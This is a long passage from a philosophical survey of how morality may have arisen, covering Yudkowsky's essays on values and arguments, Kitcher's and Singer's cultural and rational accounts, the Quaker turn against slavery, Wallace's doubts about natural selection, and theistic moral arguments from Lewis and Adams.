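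Still, the account of Gandhi implies that universal kindness will appear only in creatures that argue, that its preachers will appeal to feelings their listeners already have, and that it will be rarer than love of family, which needs no argument. All of this seems to be true, but the account doesn't show how likely someone like Gandhi was to appear. The taste for simple rules can't be very powerful, since for most of history people seem to have been comfortable with a rule against hurting others that made an exception for foreigners.

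(Some readers doubted that Gandhi was a good example. One cited the American organiser Saul Alinsky, who thought Gandhi chose nonviolence because Indians had no guns. Another answered that Gandhi had run a high risk of torture for a small chance of success, and that a fellow Hindu killed him for being too friendly to Muslims.)

### The charge of circularity

Even with every step explained, the questioner is still amazed. Evolution lets elephants starve when their last teeth wear out, and it never evolved an anaesthetic for a dying gazelle. How did something so ugly produce anything as beautiful as mercy? (The questioner rejects the idea of a designer, and the answerer says that a designer's love would need explaining too.)

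The answerer's central reply is that the beauty of a Bach fugue can't be found in the sound waves alone. To find a measure of it, you have to look in a human brain, and the same is true of mercy. Evolution gave people a large collection of values that have nothing to do with fitness as such, and people are impressed by what evolution did because they judge it by those values. When Yudkowsky revised *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* for a book, he put this more sharply, saying that the questioner is marvelling that "your values coincide with themselves". A child might be amazed in the same way that, out of all the world's languages, everyone around her happens to speak the one that makes sense.

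The questioner argues that altruism matters because it gives life a higher meaning than selfishness. The answerer replies that this only appeals to another human value. To see a real coincidence, you would need to judge human values from a standpoint with no values of its own, which the answerer calls "a ghost of perfect emptiness". Such a ghost would have no reason to prefer love to hate. A standard outside humanity that approved of love would not help the questioner either, because it would be far too great a coincidence for evolution, working on survival and reproduction, to have led us to that same standard. The philosopher Sharon Street had already developed an argument of this kind at length.

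In the end the questioner proposes calling the appearance of love a moral miracle rather than a physical one, and the answerer agrees. A physical miracle would disrupt the order of nature, whereas a moral miracle has ordinary causes but is immensely good by the standards it brought into the world.

### When surprise is reasonable

An event can have ordinary causes and still be very unlikely. The answerer compares the first love to the first replicator, the molecule from which all life descends, and says it arose by pure accident. Such an accident breaks no law of nature, but for all anyone knows, it may happen on fewer than one planet in a billion. This raises the question of which kinds of surprise the circularity argument removes.

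Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of a thousand intelligent species care about the suffering of strangers. Suppose also that all thousand approve of their own values, since valuing something is largely approving of it. If a member of any of these species says, "How lucky that we came to value the right things", she is marvelling at something that was certain to seem true to her. Yudkowsky's argument is decisive against that kind of wonder.

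But a human being may instead say, "How odd that we came to care about strangers." In this example, the chance of that was one in twenty. Yudkowsky could reply that any exact set of values is improbable, just as any exact hand of cards is, and that every species will think its own values special. That is a good reply to someone impressed only by how particular human values are, but it doesn't work here, because we can describe caring about strangers without admiring it. A biologist from one of the other 950 species, who felt nothing about anyone's pain, could still notice that humans feed unrelated people who will never repay them, and that selection rarely produces animals that do this. Darwin was similarly puzzled by men who die for their comrades, and his puzzle was about descendants, so it didn't depend on his approving of such men.

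Surprise of this kind can also teach us something. Suppose you are undecided between two theories. On one, 80 per cent of intelligent social species come to care about strangers, and on the other 5 per cent do. You give the theories equal odds, and then you learn that humans care. The probability of the first theory rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

Learning that humans approve of their own values would not change the odds between the two theories, because both predict it with certainty. But anyone who proposes such a theory already knows how humans turned out, and it is easy to build a theory that gives a known outcome a high probability.

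The answerer tells the questioner that if the facts surprise you, you should question the model that made you expect otherwise. A believer in the 5 per cent theory in the example should do just that. The advice is good, but it implies that the surprise is informative, whereas the charge of circularity implies that it is a mistake. One commenter on the dialogue made a similar point. He agreed that love had to come from something that wasn't love, but said that whether its existence is surprising depends on how likely love is once intelligence has evolved, which he didn't know.

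### Minds that no argument would move

The empty ghost also appears in another of Yudkowsky's essays, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he argues that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every possible mind. This mattered to him in practice because he thought an AI would share human values only if its designers built them in.

Around two to the power of a trillion possible minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. Yudkowsky also gives a more mechanical argument. Suppose a mind's acceptance of an argument consists in a transistor putting out +3 volts. Someone could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in the argument can prevent this, so whether an argument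 is compelling depends on the mind that hears it.

Yudkowsky thinks this is as true of factual beliefs as of moral ones. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule due to Laplace gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as carefully and get 2/7, because it began with different assumptions. It might be sure that the barrel started with six red and six white balls and that drawn balls are not put back, so two red and five white remain. Yudkowsky says you would be left with a rock if you took away every assumption from a mind in the hope of finding an impartial judge underneath.

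This answers the question about Sidgwick's superior bee. An argument against killing could persuade her only if she already minds killing at least a little or has some other value that counts against it.

However, the essay would not be enough to refute moral realism. Realists who think cruelty is wrong whatever anyone believes can accept that a mind with a little grey man in it might disagree, and still hold that it would be mistaken. Yudkowsky himself says that a fact about a barrel is still a fact when some possible mind refuses to believe it.

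The two cases also differ in a more worrying way. If the person who was sure about the six red balls draws a seventh, she has to admit that she was wrong. It isn't clear what could force the same admission from a woman who thinks it her duty to kill her brothers, since she could be right about every fact and still go on killing them.

### Whether this makes morality arbitrary

In several posts in the summer of 2008, Yudkowsky rejected the conclusion that morality is arbitrary and that we are kind only because we happen to be built that way. This conclusion may seem to follow if natural causes could have given us the bees' values and no argument could settle our disagreement with them.

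Yudkowsky's main answer is in *The Meaning of Right*. A child is lying on a railway track, and pressing a button pulls a string that flips a switch that stops the train. You should press the button because it pulls the string, and so on until the child lives. If someone asks why the child should live, there may be no further consequence to point to. Yudkowsky thinks "should" stands for a very long list of considerations, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. It also covers the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them, which is why he can say that people who once saw nothing wrong with slavery were mistaken.

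On this account, whether an act is right is a matter of fact. Yudkowsky compares it to the remainder when you divide 17 stones into groups of five. No stone has "remainder two" written on it, but anyone who says the remainder is three is wrong. In the same way, an act can be wrong without any physical mark of wrongness. In his view, people who decide that nothing matters because they can't find such a mark have mistaken a missing mark for a lack of value.

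Yudkowsky imagines a species with different values, the Pebblesorters, who care only about arranging pebbles in heaps of prime size. They would split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19. In his view, they don't disagree with us about what is right, because they are pursuing something else. Both species can agree about which acts save lives and which make prime heaps. Yudkowsky says he chooses the human side because it is right, not because it is human. A Pebblesorter could defend prime heaps in the same way. Yudkowsky knows this but doesn't think it matters, because he doesn't use "right" to mean whatever a speaker happens to care about.

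This deals with one meaning of "arbitrary". Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply that we might as well behave like bees, or that killing your brother would become right if everybody came to like it. But "arbitrary" can also mean that nothing beyond our own values favours them over the bees', which Yudkowsky accepts. That will disappoint anyone who wants the bees to be mistaken, as realists usually do.

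The account also has trouble with moral disagreement between people. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, a later essay, Yudkowsky writes that people who attach different standards to the word "fair" don't disagree about fairness but want different things. They disagree only when they share a standard and one of them has made a mistake, for example about how many pies there are to divide. Yet when two people quarrel over abortion, each thinks the other is wrong, and it would be strange to tell them that they have been talking about different subjects. Yudkowsky can reply that human brains are similar enough for people to share an underlying standard, but how far that is true is an empirical question.

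Darwin retold a case that tests this view. A magistrate in Western Australia reported that an Aboriginal man on his farm, whose wife had died of a disease, felt bound to kill a woman from a distant tribe in return. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison. The man stayed for months, but he grew thin and could not rest, and he explained that his wife's spirit was haunting him. Then he disappeared for over a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said that he had killed a woman. The story comes second-hand from a colonial official, but assuming it is accurate, its implications depend on why the man felt this duty. If the feeling rested on a false belief about spirits, he was mistaken by a standard that he may have shared with the magistrate, and learning the truth might have freed him from the duty. If he would have felt the same duty even after learning all the facts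 and hearing every argument, then on Yudkowsky's account he and the magistrate were not disagreeing about right and wrong.

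## The view that culture and reasoning built morality on evolved feelings

The man in Western Australia who felt bound to avenge his wife had feelings that evolution can probably explain, such as grief and attachment. But he had to learn from other people that he should kill a woman from a distant tribe. Someone who grew up in the magistrate's family could have felt the same grief without feeling that duty. Many philosophers and anthropologists think that natural selection produced capacities such as sympathy, resentment and an ability to follow rules, and that people developed most of morality from these. Some of them attribute this development mostly to culture, meaning whatever people learn from one another, and others attribute it mostly to reasoning.

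### Rules that make up for limited sympathy

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set out the fullest cultural account in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and defended it against critics in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012). He starts with apes that care about one another a little. Their caring varies in how much weight an animal gives to another's wishes, which animals it cares about, and in which situations. A chimpanzee might share fruit with an ally on most days, ignore everyone else, and abandon the ally when food is short. When an animal fails to respond to another's wishes in this way, Kitcher calls it an altruism failure.

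Our ancestors had enough altruism to live together in groups of both sexes and all ages, but so little that they kept falling out. Apes repair such quarrels mainly by touch. In her review of the book in the London Review of Books, Amia Srinivasan mentions that chimpanzees spend up to six hours a day huddled together when a group is under stress. This leaves less time for everything else and limits how many animals can live and work together.

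Once people had language, they could talk about what kept going wrong. Kitcher imagines them sitting round a fire, as ethnographers have seen hunter-gatherers do, and agreeing to punish whatever had caused the latest trouble. Someone tempted to eat in secret would then remember the punishment and hold back. Later, people came to obey out of respect for authority, admiration for heroes in stories, or fear of a watching god. Kitcher thinks the earliest rule-makers had to listen to every adult, because a small band needed every member. He relies on studies of the !Kung of southern Africa, who go to great lengths to stop any member rising above the rest.

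Kitcher thinks this process began at least 50,000 years ago, and probably much earlier. In his account, rules made it easier to cooperate, cooperating widened people's sympathies, and people with wider sympathies noticed new problems and made more rules. Within about the last ten thousand years, people began to keep herds and live in larger societies, and some became much more powerful than others. Many rules since then have divided people or protected the powerful, and Kitcher regards these as distortions of the original project. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that explicit rules have mostly done harm, and that the good in human life comes from sympathies that developed as people foraged together. Kitcher replies that rules and sympathies shaped each other.

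Game theory can show why animals that return favours do well, but Kitcher points out that returning favours is different from having a rule about it. People already had many explicit rules five thousand years ago, and an account of morality has to explain how they came to make them. Kitcher admits that his own explanation is partly guesswork. For the oldest stages, he claims only to show how people could have moved from one to the next by natural means.

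That modest aim causes trouble later in the book, because Kitcher uses the origin of morality to define moral progress. On his view, people make progress when they change their rules to repair altruism failures better. A moral statement is true if people would adopt it in making such progress and keep it through all further progress. "Lying is bad" probably counts as true, since people who live together will always need information from one another. But a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that norms may have begun for other reasons, such as to stop people from disgusting one another at meals or spreading parasites. If they did, repairing altruism failures was not their original purpose, and Kitcher loses his standard of progress.

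The philosopher Allen Buchanan has a different worry. Suppose a group oppresses a weak minority so thoroughly that the minority causes no trouble. If the purpose of morality is to avoid the harm done by quarrels, this group has nothing to repair. If the purpose is to make people respond to one another whatever the consequences, then Kitcher seems to have put a moral ideal into what he offers as natural history. Kitcher replies that quarrels are a symptom, like the pain from an infection, and that the cause to treat is people's limited responsiveness to one another. This is a good answer for a band whose members all need one another, but a weaker one for a rich country and the poor of another continent, because the rich can ignore the poor for a long time without suffering for it.

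### How norms spread, and how they change genes

For assurance that evolution would have allowed rules like these to last, Kitcher relies on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and showed in 1992 that punishment can sustain cooperation in large groups. Suppose that obeying a norm lowers a person's fitness by 1 unit, and that each of 20 neighbours will take 0.1 units from anyone who disobeys. Disobeying avoids the loss of 1 unit but brings a loss of 2, so obeying is the better option. Punishing also lowers the punisher's fitness, so people might leave it to others, but a group can also punish those who don't punish. When almost everyone obeys, little punishment is needed, so punishers lose very little fitness.

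This calculation is the same whatever the norm requires. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their title, which refers to the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Punishment could equally well support a norm of sharing meat or a norm of avenging a death by killing a stranger.

People also copy one another, and they tend to copy what most people do. Suppose that 60 per cent of a band share their meat, and that every child looks at three adults chosen at random and does what at least two of them do. The chance that a child will share is

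0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

If each generation learns in the same way, the figure rises to about 97 per cent in five generations. If it had started at 40 per cent, sharing would have almost disappeared in the same time. Two neighbouring bands that start out slightly different can therefore end up with opposite customs.

This matters for the old dispute about group selection. Migration blurs the genetic differences between groups, but newcomers usually learn the local rules, and their children nearly always do, so groups can keep different norms even as they exchange members. Groups whose norms help them prosper then grow, absorb others, or are imitated by their neighbours. Darwin's account of brave tribes therefore makes more sense if the tribes differed in customs rather than genes.

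Norms may have changed genes in turn. Genes for digesting milk as an adult became common where people kept cattle, because that custom made them useful. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think something similar happened with rules. If people who broke norms lost partners, mates or sometimes their lives, selection would have favoured those who learned the local rules quickly and felt bad about breaking them. Proponents call the result "norm psychology", which Heyes (2023) describes as a set of mental mechanisms that, in their view, genetic evolution has specialised for dealing with social rules. Heyes herself thinks that general learning abilities, together with what children learn from the people around them, could also enable people to deal with these rules.

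The dispute is hard to settle because every child grows up among people who enforce rules. But on either view, people are born ready to adopt almost any norm, including cruel ones.

### Whether moral norms are a kind of their own

Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, argue that people who say "morality evolved" often fail to say which of three things they mean. They may mean that parts of our moral psychology evolved, such as sympathy or anger at cheats. They may mean that a general capacity for norms evolved, so that people readily learn, follow and enforce rules about anything from dress to killing. Or they may mean that a capacity specifically for moral judgement evolved, distinct from the one we use for etiquette. Machery and Mallon find fairly good evidence for the first two, but think that little of interest to philosophers follows from either. They find no good evidence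 for an evolved capacity specifically for moral judgement.

Psychologists once seemed to have evidence of an inborn distinction between morality and convention. Young children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with her permission. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later experiments by Kelly and colleagues that cast doubt on whether people's answers consistently follow this distinction.

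In *Morality: A Historical Invention*, a chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology*, Machery goes further and argues that treating moral norms as a separate kind is a habit some societies acquired over their history. Languages generally have words for "ought", "good" and "bad", but many have no word that means "moral". This is some evidence for his view, though people can draw a distinction without having a word for it. If Machery is right, Darwin's prediction is too strong. An intelligent social species would probably have norms and feel guilty about breaking them, but it might see no difference in kind between killing a neighbour and eating with the wrong hand.

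It would matter less to the adoptive mother who notices that she favours her son. She wants to treat the children equally because she thinks she ought to, and her motive would be the same whether she called that morality or just how decent people behave.

### Reasons that reach beyond the group

Copying and punishment explain why people keep their group's norms, but not why anyone would criticise a norm that all the neighbours accept. Kitcher came to see this as a gap in his book. The people he imagines round a fire voice complaints and make suggestions, but they don't argue about whether a new rule fits the ones they already have. He conceded to Buchanan that real people would have had such arguments.

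Henry Sidgwick relied on this kind of reasoning when he told Darwin that "a superior bee" would find a milder way than killing to limit the population. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that anyone who thinks clearly can see that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. A bee who saw this would value her brothers' lives as much as her own. But a bee who didn't mind the killing seemed to lack any concern from which this reasoning could start.

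In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer starts instead from the need to justify yourself to others. Suppose a hunter keeps the best meat and the others ask him why. "Because I want it" won't persuade them, since they want it too, so he says that he did most of the work. The others may accept that reason, but it applies to anyone who does most of the work, and next week it may entitle someone else to the best meat. By arguing this way, he has granted that his interests don't count for more just because they are his. Sooner or later somebody asks why the group's interests should count for more than those of the people over the hill, and "because they're ours" is much like the answer he has already given up. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people step onto for their own purposes without knowing how far it will take them.

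Logic alone doesn't force the hunter to give outsiders the same concern as his own group. He could consistently recommend the rule "Everyone should put their own people first" to the people over the hill. To reject it, he needs some further reason for thinking that it doesn't matter which group a person belongs to. He also has to justify himself only to those whose good opinion he needs, so people he doesn't need can't make him explain how he treats them.

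Darwin thought that once small tribes had joined into nations, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend his sympathies to all his countrymen, and after that only "an artificial barrier" would stop him extending them to everyone. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, quote this passage with some approval but think it explains little. The capacity to reason makes wider sympathy possible, but nearly all human beings have had that capacity, and most of them never extended their sympathies very far.

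Moral realists think that reasoning can lead people towards impartiality because impartiality is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Suppose a woman believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 because she has followed a proof that there is always one between a number and its double. We explain her belief by the proof, not by what helped her ancestors to reproduce. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, writing in Nautilus, treats the belief that it is wrong to deny girls an education in the same way. Sex has no bearing on the ability to learn, education serves interests that all people have, and going without it does serious harm. If those are good reasons, a person can believe the conclusion because she has seen that it is true. FitzPatrick claims only that science leaves open the possibility that moral truths exist.

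Kitcher objects that we know roughly how eyes and instruments detect physical things, but nobody has explained how sympathy or reflection could detect a moral fact. People who see someone torturing a cat judge at once that it is wrong, but they grew up among people who taught them to. A realist can answer that nobody has an organ for detecting prime numbers either. Kitcher accepts the comparison and gives up realism about mathematics too, which is consistent but further than many people will want to go. Even so, the two subjects differ in how disagreements end, since mathematicians who disagree about a proof usually find the mistake, while people can disagree about abortion for a lifetime.

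The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people usually make moral judgments from a gut feeling and look for reasons afterwards. In one study he cites, people judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How upset they felt predicted their verdicts well, but whether they thought anyone had been harmed did not.

That result is less damaging than it looks. A person may believe that disrespect is wrong even when it harms nobody, and then her verdict follows from that belief. Quick judgements can also rest on earlier thought, as when a chess master sees the right move before she can say why. Haidt himself allows that people sometimes reason their way to a moral view, though he thinks this is rare, and he mentions philosophers as likely examples. Even rare reasoning could matter a great deal, because people copy norms. A few people could work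 out a new rule by argument, and millions who had never heard the argument could then follow it.

### How some Quakers gave up slavery

John Woolman was a young clerk in colonial New Jersey when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but it troubled him. Later he refused to write such papers, published an essay against slaveholding in 1754, and spent years visiting fellow Quakers who owned slaves. In 1758 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and in 1776 it resolved to expel members who kept slaves.

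Kitcher rejects the "Discovery View", on which people make moral progress by finding moral truths that were there all along, as Justice Everywhere explains in *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. Woolman is one of his main examples of progress without discovery. Woolman felt for people whose suffering his neighbours ignored, though Kitcher says that nothing marked this sympathy as an advance. Woolman also challenged the arguments that many learned and pious people gave for ignoring the suffering. That reopened a conversation, and the group eventually changed its rules.

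A moral realist will say Woolman saw that slavery was wrong. Rottschaefer (2012) argues that Kitcher also needs moral facts, whether or not he admits it, to call the change progress. Without them, it is hard to explain why Woolman was more perceptive than his neighbours rather than just more squeamish.

Singer's account fits what happened when Woolman argued with slaveholders. In his journal he describes a Quaker who said that Africans descended from Cain, the first murderer in the Bible, and that God meant them to be slaves. Woolman showed that this was a bad reason by pointing out that, according to the Bible, only Noah's family survived the Flood, and Noah did not descend from Cain. But, as Haidt would expect, one of those present then replied that the Flood had never reached the land where Cain's family lived.

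In 1688, four settlers at Germantown in Pennsylvania had already protested to the Quaker meetings that slavery broke the golden rule, but the yearly meeting declined to give a judgement. The argument was as good then as it was seventy years later, and if slavery is wrong as a matter of fact, it was wrong in 1688 too. So neither the truth nor the argument can explain by itself why Quakers changed when they did. This needn't be a problem for realists, since people also took a long time to accept that the Earth moves. But realists do need to add a good deal of ordinary history to explain the timing. Kitcher's account consists mostly of such history, though its weakness is that it could have accommodated almost any date.

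The enslaved woman in the bill of sale presumably didn't need Woolman to tell her what was wrong with the sale, but no one felt obliged to answer her. Kitcher admits that progress has often depended on power and has come when the voices of excluded people "became too loud to ignore".

Historians disagree about whether people gave up slavery out of moral concern or economic self-interest. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave trade as the West Indian colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though it may have affected who was willing to listen to moral arguments.

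### When concern widens and when it shrinks

Any theory based on mutual advantage has more trouble explaining concern for animals, because animals can't return favours, spread gossip or rebel. Buchanan and Powell note that many countries now ban blood sports and pay for less painful methods of slaughter, often against the interests of powerful industries. A band of early humans who treated animals this way would have gone short of meat, skins and labour. Many societies also spend heavily on severely disabled people who will never contribute to anyone's prosperity. Buchanan and Powell conclude that selection for cooperation doesn't explain such concern, though they don't think the concern conflicts with evolutionary theory.

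One suggestion is that impartial altruism is reciprocity generalised too far. In a small band where everybody gossips, it is a good policy to be kind to nearly everyone you meet. A brain that learned this policy might keep applying it to people on the other side of the world, who will never find out. This may well be part of the explanation, since the taste for sugar persisted in the same way after sugar stopped being scarce. But for most of history, people who were kind to everyone in their band could still kill people in the next one. Buchanan and Powell mention the Rwandan genocide, in which many killers used machetes on their own neighbours. Evidently, seeing a victim's face was not enough to make them kind. So the suggestion helps explain where the feeling comes from, but not why some people receive kindness and others don't.

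Trade is a plausible explanation for why people came to treat strangers fairly. Henrich and colleagues ran experiments with money in fifteen societies, and reported in 2010 that people who bought more of their food in markets also tended to offer larger shares to an anonymous partner. Someone who deals with strangers every day has a use for norms about treating them fairly. Kitcher makes a related argument that rich countries can't safely neglect the world's poor, who can now get dangerous weapons. Buchanan and Powell think this is mostly wishful. The costs of global inequality fall mainly on the people who are already worst off, and animals can't retaliate when they are mistreated. Markets don't always encourage fair treatment either, since the slave trade was itself a market.

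Buchanan and Powell think security is a condition that allows moral concern to widen. They compare human morality to the armour that water fleas grow only if they detect signs of predators while developing. Similarly, they suggest, people who grow up with signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, raids or competition for scarce food, develop a morality that covers only their own group. Where those signs are few, people can develop wider sympathies and may be persuaded by arguments like Singer's. Selection would have favoured this flexibility over fixed hostility or fixed openness because Pleistocene bands faced both kinds of conditions.

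On this account, moral concern can shrink as easily as it grows, and the appearance of a threat is enough to shrink it. A politician who persuades people that a minority is diseased or plotting against them can produce much the same effect as a real epidemic or plot. If frightened people then treat the minority as enemies, some of the minority will become hostile, and the fear will seem justified. Buchanan and Powell therefore describe the recent widening of moral concern as not inevitable "or perhaps even probable".

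The theory explains why it is easier to be generous in good times, but it doesn't fit every case. The Philadelphia Quakers acted against slave-trading in 1758, during a bloody frontier war in Pennsylvania that some Quakers saw as God's punishment for their sins. Danger seems to have made them more willing to examine their consciences, perhaps partly because the people they feared were not the people they enslaved.

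## The view that nature alone cannot account for morality

The Quakers who turned against slavery would have explained their change of heart more simply than Kitcher or Singer do. They believed that God speaks in the conscience of anyone willing to listen. Many philosophers and a few scientists have held similar views. They accept that natural causes explain a lot about kindness, but doubt that they can explain why anyone is bound by a duty or how anyone comes to know what duty requires. Wallace is the most surprising of them, because he co-discovered natural selection with Darwin.

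### Wallace and the prisoners who walked back

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that his own theory of natural selection explained every plant and animal but did not fully explain human beings. Selection favors only traits that are useful to a creature at the time. He thought early humans had several traits they had no use for, including a hairless back and a brain much larger than a forager needed.

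Wallace accepted, as Darwin would a year later, that justice and kindness help a tribe to defeat its rivals, so selection can favour them. But people also attach a "peculiar sanctity" to what they think is right, quite unlike how they feel about what is merely useful, and he could not see how usefulness would produce that feeling.

Wallace's test case was truthfulness. Few laws forbid lying, and most people excuse it in love, war and trade, yet some people will not lie whatever the consequences. After an uprising of the Santals, a hill people of India, their captors released some prisoners on parole to work for wages. When cholera broke out and the men had to leave, two hundred of them walked thirty miles back to prison and handed their earnings to the guard. Wallace argued that truth must be about equally useful to all such peoples, and asked why the Santals then held it sacred when others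 hardly cared about it.

Wallace concluded that people have a sense of right and wrong that does not come from experience of what is useful. Custom and religion affect which acts people apply it to, so it can go astray. Since this sense, like the large brain, seemed to have appeared long before people needed it, he inferred that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution for a purpose, as breeders guide the evolution of cattle. Someone who knew all the laws of evolution but had never heard of farming might wrongly insist that nobody had bred the London dray-horse. Wallace admitted that needing a separate intelligence was a disadvantage of his theory, and that the true law might be too deep for anyone to discover.

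The American philosopher Chauncey Wright answered him the same year in *Limits of Natural Selection*. Wright thought that a sense of obligation is useful to any society, even if people sometimes attach it to useless acts. Most people learn rules from reward and punishment, and in time they obey without thinking about consequences. Wright compared a man ruined by his honesty to a bee that dies when it stings. Nobody infers from the bee's death that stings are useless, or that they prepare bees for some higher future. He also pointed out that small children tell the truth before they have any idea of duty, and have to learn to lie.

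Twenty years later, Wallace was attributing the moral sense to an "influx" from a spiritual world. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie replied in *Natural Selection and the Spiritual World* (*The Westminster Review*, 1890). He argued that if tribes survive because their members feel strongly for the tribe, we should expect moral feeling to be unreflecting, which is what had puzzled Wallace. He also quoted an earlier chapter of Wallace's book, which lists sympathy and "the sense of right" among the qualities that selection would favour.

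Both critics relied on selection for the good of the group more freely than most biologists would today, but their main point doesn't depend on it, because partner choice also rewards people who keep their word without calculating. Wallace also had what he needed to answer his own question. If custom helps determine what the moral sense attaches to, it can explain why the Santals cared so much about truth, and a naturalist can give the same explanation. None of this settles whether the prisoners really ought to have gone back, which is the question later opponents of naturalism have mostly started from.

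### Whether obligation needs an authority

In *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe*, the opening part of his popular defence of Christianity, the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis imagines hearing a drowning man cry for help. He says you will probably feel a desire to help and a stronger desire to stay safe, but you will also feel that you ought to help anyway. Lewis argues that this sense of obligation cannot be another instinct, because we use it to judge between instincts, just as a sheet of music is not one of the notes on the piano. He also argues that if your mind contained only these two instincts, the stronger would always win.

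Darwin had already described a creature whose memory supports its weaker desire, because fear passes and attachment lasts, so this argument gives us little reason to look beyond nature. Lewis makes a better argument in *Mere Christianity*. If someone says we ought to be unselfish because it is good for society, he asks why we should care about society when doing so doesn't benefit us. The only answer left is that we ought to be unselfish, which just repeats the original claim. The philosopher Mark Linville makes a similar point against the science writer Michael Shermer, who said that asking why we should be moral is like asking why we should be hungry. Linville replies that, in that case, telling people they ought to be moral is like telling them they ought to be hungry.

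Lewis and Linville are right that a description of our feelings does not give us a reason to act on them. It is less clear that a god would supply one. If we ought to be unselfish because God commands it, we can still ask why we ought to obey God. If the reason is that he will punish us, then we obey out of prudence, not morality. If the reason is that we owe obedience to a good creator, then we had an obligation before he commanded anything.

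The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* sets out a more careful version by the philosopher Robert Adams. Adams thinks an obligation is more than a good reason to act. Someone who makes a mistake in logic has ignored a good reason and may feel silly, but she has no cause to feel guilty. Guilt and blame are appropriate when a person fails to do what others can rightly require of her, for example as a parent or citizen. He concludes that obligations consist in the demands of a social relationship. But human societies sometimes make wicked demands, and we think people can be obliged to defy them. A relationship with a perfectly good God would give rise to demands that no society could override. Adams holds that moral obligations are identical to God's commands, much as water is H₂O, so people can know their obligations without knowing what they consist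 in.

This explains well why wrongdoing seems to wrong someone. But the adoptive mother who favours her son already has her daughter to answer to. The girl can demand fair treatment, and the demand seems to have authority even if no neighbour supports it. Adams would say that something must give the demand that authority. John Stuart Mill thought nothing outside the mind had to, because conscience needs no legislator any more than logic does. Erik Wielenberg, an atheist and a moral realist, thinks some moral truths are basic, meaning that nothing further makes them true. Many people find such truths very strange, but a command that creates duties just by being given is hardly less strange.

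John Hare, another defender of divine commands, adds two questions about motivation for the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks that people should rise above their tribal instincts and promote everyone's happiness. According to the summary in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 8.4*, Hare asks how creatures with mostly selfish and tribal motives can do that, and why they should expect to be happy if they try while others don't. Hare thinks that religion has answers and that Greene has none. Even if he is right, people can need help and reassurance that nobody is there to give, so his questions are a better reason to hope that God exists than to believe it.

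### Where a designer's goodness would come from

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. The same question about God's commands is awkward for theists. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, it was wrong before he forbade it. If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, he could have made it a duty by commanding it.

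Adams answers by separating what is good from what is obligatory. God's commands make acts obligatory, but God is good by nature and commands only with a view to the good, so he could not have commanded cruelty for its own sake. This removes most of the arbitrariness from the commands. But Adams also holds that other things are good because they resemble God, so he has to say that love is good because God is loving. Many people find it more natural to say that God is good partly because he is loving.

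Yudkowsky raises a related difficulty in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*. If a "shadowy figure" had steered evolution towards love, he says, we would still have to explain how that figure came to want love. Natural selection can explain how human beings came to love, step by step, starting from something that wasn't love. Yudkowsky concludes that the figure must itself have evolved, so there is no point in supposing that it exists.

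That conclusion is too quick, because theists do not think God acquired his values at all. Crummett and Swenson discuss the same worry about God's moral knowledge in *God and moral knowledge*. They say God is not the kind of thing that can be mistaken about right and wrong, just as a human being is not the kind of thing that can become a tree. They also do not think this makes God a complicated thing to believe in, because, they say, we can derive his power, knowledge and goodness from the single property of perfection.

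If they are right, the question "Why does the designer love?" has an answer, or at least a stopping place. But we can derive mercy from perfection only if we already count mercy as a perfection, and a perfect Pebblesorter would presumably care about prime heaps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue raises a similar objection about intelligence: if someone postulates a perfect essence of intelligence, whose will it be, and what will it want?

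Every explanation stops somewhere, so theists can reasonably stop at God's nature, but atheists can stop at a moral truth in the same way. If it can be a necessary truth that God is loving, Wielenberg can say it is a necessary truth that cruelty is wrong, without appealing to a designer. However, he lacks an account of how we came to know that cruelty is wrong.

### Whether moral knowledge would be a lucky accident

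Crummett and Swenson think that a naturalist who is also a moral realist should regard conscience like a stopped clock, which might be right but which we have no reason to trust. On naturalism, the causes of our moral beliefs favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If those beliefs also match moral truths that hold independently of us, that seems to be luck. But if God wanted people to know right from wrong, he could have guided evolution, or set up the laws of nature, so that they would.

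Linville illustrates the worry with a low-ranking wolf that gives way to the leader of the pack. He suggests that if wolves became intelligent, such a wolf would think it a moral fact that the leader's interests count for more than its own. In *From Goodness to God* (2012), Angus Ritchie agrees that only theism explains how we can know moral truths. He stresses that he accepts evolution by natural selection, and that he doesn't think only religious people are good or have reason to be.

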